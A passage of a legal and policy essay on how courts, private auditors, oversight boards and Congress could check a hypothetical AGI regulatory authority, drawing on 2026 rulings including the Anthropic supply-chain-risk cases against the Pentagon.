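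As with slow procedure, whether companies gain from a disabled AI commission depends on whether they need a license before they train models. If the commission's members were fired, companies that don't need a license would be free of its oversight, while those that do would have to wait until the Senate confirmed replacements.

Protecting agency staff instead of agency heads may not work either. A rule that the Office of Personnel Management finalized in February 2026 would let the administration strip job protection from about 50,000 career officials who influence policy. Opponents are challenging the rule in court. Mukunda worries that a technical expert who found a favored company's model unsafe could be fired for saying so.

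### Deference and presidential responsibility

Roberts supported the ruling against Slaughter by quoting a law review article by Kagan, who dissented. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), written before she became a judge, Kagan observed that insulating agencies from the president "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority over the insulated activities". Roberts took this to mean that independent agencies had never been free of politics.

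Kagan's article mainly argued that presidential direction makes agencies more effective and more accountable, though she did not claim that the Constitution requires it. She also concluded that if judges defer to agencies because agencies answer to voters through the president, judges should defer most when the president has taken responsibility for a decision and least when an independent agency has made it.

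By that standard, an insulated AGI authority would have had a weak claim to deference, since voters would have had about as little control over its heads as over judges. After Slaughter, a new president could replace those heads immediately on taking office. A judge who read "the public" narrowly and voided a halt order would be overruling officials whom an elected president controls. Kagan's argument about accountability in her Loper Bright dissent would therefore apply to the authority too.

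Roberts's opinions in Slaughter and Loper Bright are in some tension. In Slaughter he wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". In Loper Bright he gave the last word on unclear statutes to judges, whom nobody can fire for a bad ruling. The opinions are consistent if interpreting a statute is never a choice of policy. But where two readings are almost equally good, the argument in Slaughter favors letting the president choose.

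### What one presidential vote controls

This objection's strength depends on how much control voters have over a president's agencies. Voters choose a president every four years and cast one vote on everything the government does. The FTC alone enforces about 80 statutes. Someone who likes a president's tax policy and dislikes his AI policy cannot vote for one without the other. A president in a second term cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party.

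Voters also need enough information to judge a decision. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could comply only by shutting off the models for everyone. According to the company, the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Wilf-Townsend writes that the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested reply. Voters could see who was responsible for the order, as Roberts would want, but could not easily judge whether it was a good one.

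Still, presidents worry about public opinion between elections, and judges with life tenure have less reason to. Slaughter therefore strengthens the democratic objection to judicial review, though one vote on a whole government gives voters less control than Roberts's phrase suggests.

### Judges as a check on the president

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority in Slaughter but wrote a concurrence because he was troubled by its consequences. Over the decades, Congress had let independent agencies write rules, create crimes and decide cases, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them. Those powers still exist, he wrote, and "they have just been reassigned to the President". A business that the White House disliked might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third.

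Gorsuch doubted that Congress could take back the powers it had given away. Simple majorities were enough to give them away, but a president would probably veto a bill taking them back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He wrote that electoral accountability is "a good thing" but "cannot be the only thing," and concluded that the courts would have to act.

His warning fits an AI authority well. A president who controlled it could halt one company's training run and let a rival's continue. Wilf-Townsend notes that the government's toughest measures in 2026, including the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, seemed to fall on one company even when competitors were in a similar position. He also fears that a president could do favors for a few national champions. If the president can dismiss the authority's heads and many of its staff, federal judges are the main officials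 with secure tenure who can block such decisions.

This makes a good case for judicial review, but not especially for the kind Loper Bright strengthened. Independent interpretation helps when a president claims a power the statute does not give, as in the tariff case. But a president who uses the authority to punish a company may be reading the statute correctly. The abuse would lie in how the authority described the risk, or in its decision to spare the rival. Judges examine those under arbitrary-and-capricious review. Slaughter is therefore a stronger argument against Pojanowski's and Bagley's proposals to loosen that review than for ending Chevron.

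Gorsuch wants courts to do more than either kind of review allows by reviving the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to anyone else. A court that applied the doctrine strictly might strike down a statute letting the AGI authority halt any run posing "unreasonable risk to the public", because the statute lets the authority decide how much risk is unreasonable. The president would then lose that power, and Congress could restore it only by writing more exact standards.

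### Private verifiers

Some supporters of AI regulation now look for independence outside the government. Wilf-Townsend favors private auditors who would check developers' safety claims or test their models against public standards, with a federal agency overseeing the auditors. Supporters of private auditing had already argued that auditors could pay higher salaries and adapt faster than an agency. After Slaughter, auditors have another advantage because a president could not dismiss their leaders "by letter on a Friday evening". The government could still end an auditor's contract or license, but Congress could require a formal process first. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of leading AI developers' safety practices.

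Auditors have their own reasons to be lenient with companies. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms consistently underreported it. When the researchers arranged for auditors to be randomly assigned, paid fixed fees from a common fund and monitored more closely, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI law that let developers pick their own auditors would have the same flaw as the original Gujarat system.

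In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification, argues that measuring how dangerous a model is should be separate from deciding what to do about it. Competing private organizations would measure the danger, using thresholds that Congress or an agency had set, and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Elected and accountable officials would decide whether to fine a company or halt its work.

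His plan would make it harder for a president to hide inconvenient test results, if the results were public, but it would not oblige the president to act on them. The center's leadership answers to the Commerce Secretary, so an administration might also pressure the verifiers by threatening their accreditation. Testing also involves policy choices about which dangers to test for and how much evidence of danger is enough, and a private tester would make some of those choices in practice.

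### A FINRA for AI

The administration was itself considering a partly private AI regulator in July 2026. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design the body, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organization that regulates securities brokers under SEC supervision. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, Trump had not yet seen it, and officials had not settled how to fund the body or which tests it would run.

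Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal that week. Independent experts would review models for a standards body that the industry paid for and the federal government oversaw. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the proposal.

The main constitutional objection, made by Morgan (2026) in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, is about appointments. He argues that the Constitution requires a president, court or department head to appoint the people who enforce federal law, and that FINRA's staff were not appointed this way. He thinks FINRA is therefore unconstitutional and an AI version would be too. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that made the same argument in a court case against the SEC, so this is one side's position and not settled law. Wilf-Townsend, who supports private auditors,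 also sees a risk that courts will revive limits on giving government power to private bodies.

Closer supervision by the SEC might answer part of the objection, because public officials would then make the binding decisions. But a president who could dismiss the SEC's commissioners could use their power to approve or veto the AI body's rules. The SEC's statute never protected its commissioners from removal, and Gorsuch noted that only custom had kept them independent before Slaughter. If Congress instead let the AI body act without the SEC's approval, a company ordered to stop training could ask a judge to rule that the body had no lawful power.

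## How well courts could check an AGI authority

In 2026 two federal courts decided whether the Pentagon could treat Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, as a threat to national security. Anthropic won one case and lost the other. The cases are only a rough guide to how courts would check an AGI authority, because the Pentagon was acting mainly as a customer, whereas an AGI authority would regulate AI companies or run AI projects itself. But they show how judges react when officials tell them an AI system is a danger.

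### Two designations, two courts

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

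On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

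Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3 under two statutes. One, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. Anthropic could challenge the designation under the 2010 statute in an ordinary trial court, but Congress sends challenges under the 2018 Act directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on March 9.

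| | 2010 statute | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Trial court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Emergency ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left it in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Appeal | Government appealed the March ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

### What the trial judge found

Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether a supplier that openly insists on certain contract terms is an adversary that may sabotage a system. She held that the 2010 statute deals with covert acts, such as planting malicious code, so a public argument over terms falls outside it. The government argued that courts owe the most deference to predictions about security. Lin agreed that she owed it deference, but held that even "maximum deference" could not justify upholding a designation when officials gave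 no reason to expect sabotage.

The Pentagon's only explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Michael repeated the shutdown warning in a declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the real danger was a poisoned future version of Claude.

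Lin also concluded that security was not the real reason for the designation. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who held a different post, supplied it. The statute requires officials to consider milder measures, but nothing in the files showed that anyone had.

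She ruled that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. She voided the designation and permanently barred agencies from carrying it out, but left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies. The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

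Judges' lack of technical knowledge, which worries Kagan, mattered less here than one might expect. Lin did not need to know how to train a model, because Anthropic knew how and had good reason to contradict any unsupported claim by the government. Courts can rely on a plaintiff's expertise in this way only when the plaintiff understands the technology about as well as the government does.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

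The 2018 Act has a broader definition, and the D.C. Circuit read it broadly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

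Most of the opinion's legal force comes from how it defines two verbs. CCIA, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those definitions, a company manipulates its product whenever it decides what the product will refuse to do, whatever its motives.

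The government's underlying worry is serious. Anthropic cannot switch off a model that the Pentagon already has, but the Pentagon will need newer versions, and Anthropic decides during training what each version will refuse. Tests may not reveal every refusal before a model is used in battle. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by mentioning national security. But Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

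Hegseth had made the same point in democratic terms, writing that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's managers are indeed unelected, like judges and agency heads, and a company that supplies most of a military's AI could gain considerable influence over policy.

This argument clearly justifies buying from another company, but whether it justifies a national-security label is less clear. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over studying every contractor's possible use of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

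Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the Act covers only deliberate subversion through deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Whoever replaced Anthropic would then have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing.

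Henderson also relied on the Act's legislative history, which critics think the majority neglected. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it meant to address. Henderson's reading limits a definition that could otherwise cover nearly every software company, since nearly all of them decide what their products will refuse to do.

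All three judges appear to have interpreted the Act for themselves, as Loper Bright would require, but they still split over its best meaning. Independent interpretation did not help Anthropic. The majority read the definition broadly and then gave the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security, which largely decided the factual questions. An AGI authority would benefit in the same way if its statute were broad and it routinely described its forecasts as security judgments.

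### Where the two courts disagreed

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition, so both courts could be right about their own statutes. But they also disagreed on constitutional and procedural issues that hardly depended on the definitions.

One question was the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, published by *Just Security*, argues that courts should defer to real security judgments but not to invented ones. Judges must first decide which kind they are looking at, however, and in this case Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed.

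The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin refused to excuse the Pentagon's missed steps as harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The D.C. Circuit held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had objected after the Pentagon sent its materials on March 19, and Hegseth had rejected the objection on June 3. Bagley wants judges to forgive harmless mistakes, but the risk is that they will also forgive mistakes that affected the decision. An official who has publicly committed to a decision is unlikely to reverse it, so a failed objection is poor evidence that an earlier one would also have failed.

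The votes partly fit the pattern in the counts by party. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson, who wrote the dissent.

### How long the cases took

Lin blocked the first designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, and took 171 days to reach her main ruling. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days, even on an expedited schedule. Within a month of the lawsuits, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, which government agencies soon began to use. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit*, describes the judges asking how to write a fixed ruling about a technology that changes so fast.

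For a company, the emergency ruling may matter more than the final one. In April the D.C. Circuit left the designation in force. It weighed having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic told Lin that such measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. If a judge weighed a halted training run the same way, the company would probably have to wait for the final ruling while its rivals continued.

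The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit within a week, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in its other case. In October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that other case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

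### The June order and export controls

Judges might have had less to review if Anthropic had challenged the Commerce Secretary's June 2026 order on foreign access to its models. Such an order resembles an export control, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts government actions under it from the APA's judicial review sections. If the June order rested on that Act, Anthropic could not have asked a judge to find it arbitrary and capricious.

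The company could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the secretary's powers. The second argument seldom works, because the official's error has to be obvious. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese textile company on Commerce's export blacklist was unlikely to win with that argument. Loper Bright is little help in such a case, since a reading can be wrong without being obviously wrong. Secrecy weakens review further, because the government can sometimes show classified evidence to a judge without letting the company answer it.

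Congress could give an AGI authority the same exemption. Most of the review that supporters and critics of Loper Bright are arguing about would then not apply to the authority's halt orders.

### If the authority halts a private project

If Congress leaves ordinary review in place and the authority stops a company's training run, the company can sue. To have standing under Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), it must show a concrete injury that the authority caused and that a court could probably relieve. The stopped run easily meets this test. The company can argue that the authority misread the statute, ignored evidence, skipped a required step or punished it for its opinions.

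The judge could postpone the halt during the case, void it, or send it back for a better explanation. Sending it back may leave the halt in force. As Lin noted, the D.C. Circuit did this in 2026 after finding only procedural errors in the designation of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker.

People who wanted the halt have a weaker position. They can file briefs, as former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google did in Anthropic's case. But if a judge voids the halt and the authority does not appeal, they can appeal only if they show an injury of their own.

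Congress can also prevent the public from seeking judicial review. Under the 2018 Act, a party that has received notice of its exclusion can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, and the Act bars other judicial review. If Congress copied that clause into an AGI statute, only companies could challenge the authority's orders.

### If the authority misuses its own model

Suppose the authority runs its own model and uses it to search government records for its critics. No company has received an order, so nobody has an obvious reason to sue. The critics may have constitutional claims, but they must show that the search harmed them.

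In Laird v. Tatum (1972), people who objected to the Army's monitoring of civilian protests said it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that they could not sue on that basis without a specific present harm or a threat of one. Under that rule, a critic who lost a government job because of the authority's search could probably sue, but someone who only suspected that the model had a file on them probably could not.

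The APA adds an obstacle because it generally lets courts review only final agency actions, which settle a matter and have legal consequences. On one of Anthropic's claims, Lin ruled against nine agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using Claude. She excused five others, including NASA, because the evidence did not show that their steps were final. An authority that quietly ran searches on its own computers could argue that it had taken no final action.

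A judge who got past these problems could order the authority to stop. After Trump v. CASA, the order would usually protect only the people who sued. They would have little chance of winning damages, since the Supreme Court has become very reluctant to allow constitutional claims for money against federal officials. The judge would also depend on the authority for evidence that it had complied, because the authority would control the model and the records of its use.

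### If the authority ignores a warning

The hardest case for a court is when the authority does nothing. For example, testers might warn the authority that a private company's model is likely to break into outside systems, and the authority might let the training continue.

The APA bars judicial review of decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide how to spend limited staff and money, and that it does not coerce anyone by leaving them alone. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. A statute that merely allows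 the authority to halt dangerous runs would probably not overcome it.

A court can order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld, but only if the action is discrete and required by law, the Supreme Court held in Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004). Environmental groups had argued that the Bureau of Land Management failed to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Court found that the bureau's general duty to preserve the land did not meet this test, and a general duty to keep AI safe would not either. If the statute required the authority to rule on every warning within 30 days, a judge could order it to rule but could not dictate the answer.

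Someone would still need standing to challenge an AGI authority in court. In a 2006 case about a chemical that damages the ozone layer, the D.C. Circuit accepted a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 as enough for standing. The environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them were likely to get the disease.

A similar calculation might not work for AI. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that killed one person in a thousand, each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000, twice the figure in the ozone case, and a group of half a million could expect five deaths on average. But the ozone risk fell on each member separately, so some were almost certain to become ill. The AI model would have a 99 percent chance of harming nobody and a 1 percent chance of killing about 500 members. A court that requires a substantial probability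 of injury could turn the group away, even though the group's expected losses are larger. The court would also have to accept someone's estimate that the chance of disaster is 1 percent.

A state might find it easier to establish standing. Massachusetts had standing in Massachusetts v. EPA partly because rising seas threatened its coast. But in 2023 the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana lacked standing to challenge the federal government's choices about which immigrants to arrest, so states cannot count on having standing when they sue for more enforcement.

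These rules protect regulated companies better than they protect the public. A company that thinks the authority has done too much can nearly always find a judge to hear its case, while people who think the authority has done too little usually cannot. The justification is that a halt order uses the government's power against someone and inaction does not. That is less convincing when inaction exposes millions of people to a danger they cannot avoid. Stronger review of what statutes mean does not correct the imbalance, because judges cannot interpret a statute in a case they never hear.

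### An oversight board or a congressional watchdog

Other bodies can investigate without waiting for someone to sue. Two models are the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal body that examines counterterrorism programs, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The table compares what courts and bodies like these could do about an AGI authority.

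| | Courts | Oversight board | Congressional watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Life tenure | President may be able to fire members | Only Congress can remove its head |
| Technical knowledge | Mostly from the parties | Its own staff | Its own staff |
| Speed | Weeks for emergency orders, months or years for rulings | Usually months | Usually months |
| Access to information | Mainly the agency's record | Agency files, if the statute grants access | Agency files, but hard to enforce |
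| Power to begin an inquiry | None | Yes | Yes, often at Congress's request |
| Remedies | Binding orders | Reports and advice | Reports to Congress |

The Privacy Board's best-known inquiry shows that such a body can judge a program's legality sooner than a court but may be unable to stop it. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In January 2014 a majority of the Board concluded that the statute did not authorize the program. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion 16 months later, in May 2015. The program ran until late 2015, after Congress had changed the law.

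A president can also easily disable a board. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three of the Privacy Board's members, leaving too few to do much of its work. After Slaughter, it is unclear whether Congress could protect a new board's members from dismissal.

The GAO is more secure because its head serves for 15 years and Roberts's opinion in Slaughter left room for bodies that help Congress with its own work. But in Bowsher v. Synar (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a watchdog of this kind could inspect an AGI authority but could not halt its projects. It may also struggle to get documents. In 2002 a trial court dismissed the GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force because the GAO's head lacked standing.

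For a company whose training run has been halted, a court is clearly the best of the three, because it is the only one that can lift the order. A board or watchdog with access to the authority's computers would be more likely than a court to discover that the authority was misusing its own model. It could also examine an ignored warning without having to prove that anyone had been injured. But its findings would change nothing unless the authority, the president, Congress or a court acted on them.

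Congress could connect the two kinds of check by requiring the authority to publish a written answer to every serious warning within a fixed time. Courts can enforce a discrete duty like this. The requirement might also ease the problem of standing, because in FEC v. Akins (1998) the Supreme Court let voters sue for information that they said a statute entitled them to see. A judge could then order the authority to explain why it had let a training run continue, but could not order it to stop the run.

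## Who checks the courts

A court can lift an AGI authority's halt order, and a watchdog can publish the authority's mistakes, but judges and watchdogs can misuse their power too. Anyone who wants stricter judicial review of agencies therefore needs to explain who checks the judges.

### The regress argument

The problem takes three steps:

1. People who hold power may misuse it, so somebody must be able to check them.
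2. Anyone who can check them holds power too.
3. The checker therefore also needs a checker, and so on without end.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) against placing the law above the sovereign. He wrote that such a law would need a judge who could punish the sovereign, but this judge would then be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, and so on. His solution was a final authority whom nobody checks. Lawyers who give the Supreme Court the last word on statutes accept a mild version of this solution. Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the Court in 1953 that "we are infallible only because we are final".

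Giving a court, an agency or a president final authority ends the regress, but it exempts that body from the premise that every power needs a check. In *The Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison accepted the premise but saw no need for a new checker each time. Congress, the president and the courts can check one another if each can resist the other two.

The branches can keep checking one another only while each can see what the others are doing and punish abuses. They never had equal strength, and Madison did not think they needed it. But the arrangement becomes unstable if one branch is suddenly able to do far more than the others can keep track of.

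Immigration detainees can file a habeas corpus petition asking a federal judge to rule on whether the government is holding them lawfully. *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026) counts 100,793 such cases between January 2025 and December 1, 2026. Courts are supposed to decide them quickly, but judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. Detainees there still had the right to judicial review, but the government detained people faster than those courts could hear their cases.

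An authority with its own AGI might issue thousands of orders, each with a competent legal defense, before a judge had read the first. Stiglitz suspects that busy judges already accept the agency's view in routine cases. Faced with that many orders, they might accept it in nearly all cases.

The gap would be narrower if the courts had similar tools. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* explains how the legal publication Lawfare has used Anthropic's Claude to search federal court records for cases in which the government disobeyed judges, with people checking each result. Judges with good AI of their own could keep up with an authority's paperwork. They would be in a worse position if only the authority had the strongest model, or if it controlled their access to one.

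### How often Congress overrides the courts

Roberts answers objections to judicial power by saying that Congress can rewrite a statute after a court misreads it. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, searched committee reports and the later history of Supreme Court decisions to find out how often Congress overrides the Court. They counted a law as an override if it reversed a decision, changed its result or made later cases come out differently. They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

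Overrides peaked between 1991 and 1999, when Congress overrode 86 decisions, an average of more than twenty per two-year Congress. The number fell steeply after 1998, though every Congress up to 2011 overrode at least three.

Congress overrides some decisions to rebuke the Court. In 1976, for example, the Court held that an employer's disability plan could leave out pregnancy, and two years later Congress made pregnancy discrimination illegal. Most overrides, though, update an old statute with support from both parties and replace several decisions at once, as the bankruptcy law of 1978 replaced ten. This kind of override declined the most after 1998. Congress can still occasionally override a decision it objects to, but it has largely stopped updating its old statutes, which is a serious weakness in a field that changes as fast as AI.

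The cause of the decline in overrides is unclear. Richard Hasen, a law professor who published a rival count in 2013, blamed polarization. Christiansen and Eskridge replied that Congress was more polarized in the 1990s than in the 1980s, yet overrode more decisions. They suspected that impeaching President Clinton in 1998 had exhausted the judiciary committees, but their own figures on the committees' output did not support this.

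SCOTUSblog reports that they expected overrides to recover because interest groups, agencies and states would press Congress to update aging laws. They proposed Vance v. Ball State University (2013) as a test. In that case, a closely divided Court made it harder to sue employers over workplace harassment, and Justice Ginsburg's dissent asked Congress to step in. They wrote that the decline in overrides was probably long-term if Congress did not override the decision by the end of the decade, which it did not.

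Later evidence also points to a long decline in laws that override Supreme Court rulings. Christiansen and Eskridge found an override in the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, and in 2022 Congress let people take sexual harassment claims to court despite arbitration agreements that the Court's rulings would have enforced. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) is therefore too early in dating the last law that directly answered a ruling to 2009, but these are still few overrides for sixteen years. Starting in 2010, the Court narrowed what inventors can patent, and bipartisan groups in Congress have tried and failed for nearly a decade to change those rules.

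Congress overrides the courts mostly when the executive branch wants it to. Federal agencies played a noticeable part in 70 percent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge found, and got their way in three-quarters of those. Congress was also much more likely to override a decision if the Court had rejected an agency's interpretation. Loper Bright could therefore lead to more overrides, because courts are now rejecting a larger share of agency interpretations than in most counts from the Chevron years. There is little sign of an increase so far. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Roll Call that he could hardly imagine the current White House asking Congress for new authority after a defeat.

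Even a successful override can take years. In 2000 the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration had no power to regulate tobacco, and Congress granted that power in 2009. An AGI authority that lost its power over companies' internal models could not wait nine years to get it back. The authority might not even get Congress's attention, because lower courts decide most agency cases. The studies of overrides cover only the Supreme Court, so they don't show how often Congress overrides lower courts.

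Courts also respond weakly when Congress overrides their precedents. *How Courts Do and Don’t Respond to Statutory Overrides* finds that judges cut back their citations of a precedent considerably more when courts have overruled it themselves than when Congress has overridden it.

Christiansen and Eskridge predicted that a long period with few congressional overrides of the Court's statutory rulings would mainly help the executive, because agencies would update old statutes by reinterpreting them and courts would defer. Hasen thought it would help the Court at Congress's expense. Loper Bright ended the deference that the first prediction assumed, so Hasen's now looks better.

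### Restoring deference

Congress could reverse Loper Bright instead of correcting individual rulings. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats introduced a bill to restore Chevron in July 2024, weeks after the decision, but it did not pass. Even if such a law passed, the Court might strike it down, as Sarnoff expects.

The politics of restoring Chevron have also changed. Since Slaughter, the president controls nearly every agency that would benefit from deference. Democrats who restored Chevron before January 2029 would give President Trump's readings of the law more weight in court, while Republicans who campaigned against Chevron would have to give up a victory.

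A more modest option is for Congress to write clearer delegations one statute at a time, as the Court has invited it to do. A working group at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, recommended more committee staff and drafting lawyers for this purpose. Former congresswoman Allyson Schwartz (2025) presented the group's report to a Senate subcommittee. The group's two chairs, a former senator from each party, wrote, "We are not sure Congress is up to the task." The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress after Chevron* more hopefully expected the decision to push legislators to write more specific laws, but the same think tank found no change in drafting practice by 2026.

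### Taking cases away from the courts

The Constitution lets Congress make exceptions to the Supreme Court's power to hear appeals, and Congress decides what most lower courts may hear. It can use this power even after a case has begun. After the Civil War, the army arrested William McCardle, a Mississippi newspaper editor who had attacked Reconstruction, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. Congress feared that the Court would use his case to strike down its Reconstruction laws, so in 1868 it repealed the statute that allowed the appeal. The Court had already heard the arguments, but it accepted the repeal and dismissed the case.

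The Court has since been less willing to accept limits on review. In 2006 Congress overrode a ruling on military trials at Guantánamo Bay, and in the same law barred detainees there from filing habeas petitions. Two years later, in Boumediene v. Bush, the Court struck down that bar by 5 votes to 4. Limits on review of ordinary regulatory decisions, such as those Congress has set for export controls, are probably much more likely to survive than limits on review of imprisonment, but judges still decide whether a limit on their own power is valid.

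Barring judicial review is also a blunter check than an override, which corrects one reading of a statute and leaves the agency subject to the corrected version. A law that barred courts from reviewing an AGI authority's halt orders would protect the authority from mistaken judges, but also when it broke the law.

### Changing the judges

Appointments are the most regular check on the courts, and Dahl thought they kept the Supreme Court's views close to those of lasting national majorities. But they work slowly, depend on chance, and require the president and the Senate to agree. Democrats won a Senate majority in November 2026, so from January 2027 they can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, but they cannot nominate judges themselves.

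Congress can also change the number of Justices by ordinary law, as it did several times before settling on nine in 1869. In 1937 the Senate refused Franklin Roosevelt's request for up to six more, although his party held a huge majority. This check is powerful because a new majority on the Court could overturn Loper Bright within a year or two. But if one party adds four seats, the other can add six when it next wins, and each new majority in Congress would have little reason to treat the Court as an independent check.

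Fixed terms would avoid that race. Many proposals would give each Justice an 18-year term, so that a president would fill one of the nine seats every two years. Scholars disagree about whether Congress can do this by statute, since the Constitution lets judges serve "during good Behaviour".

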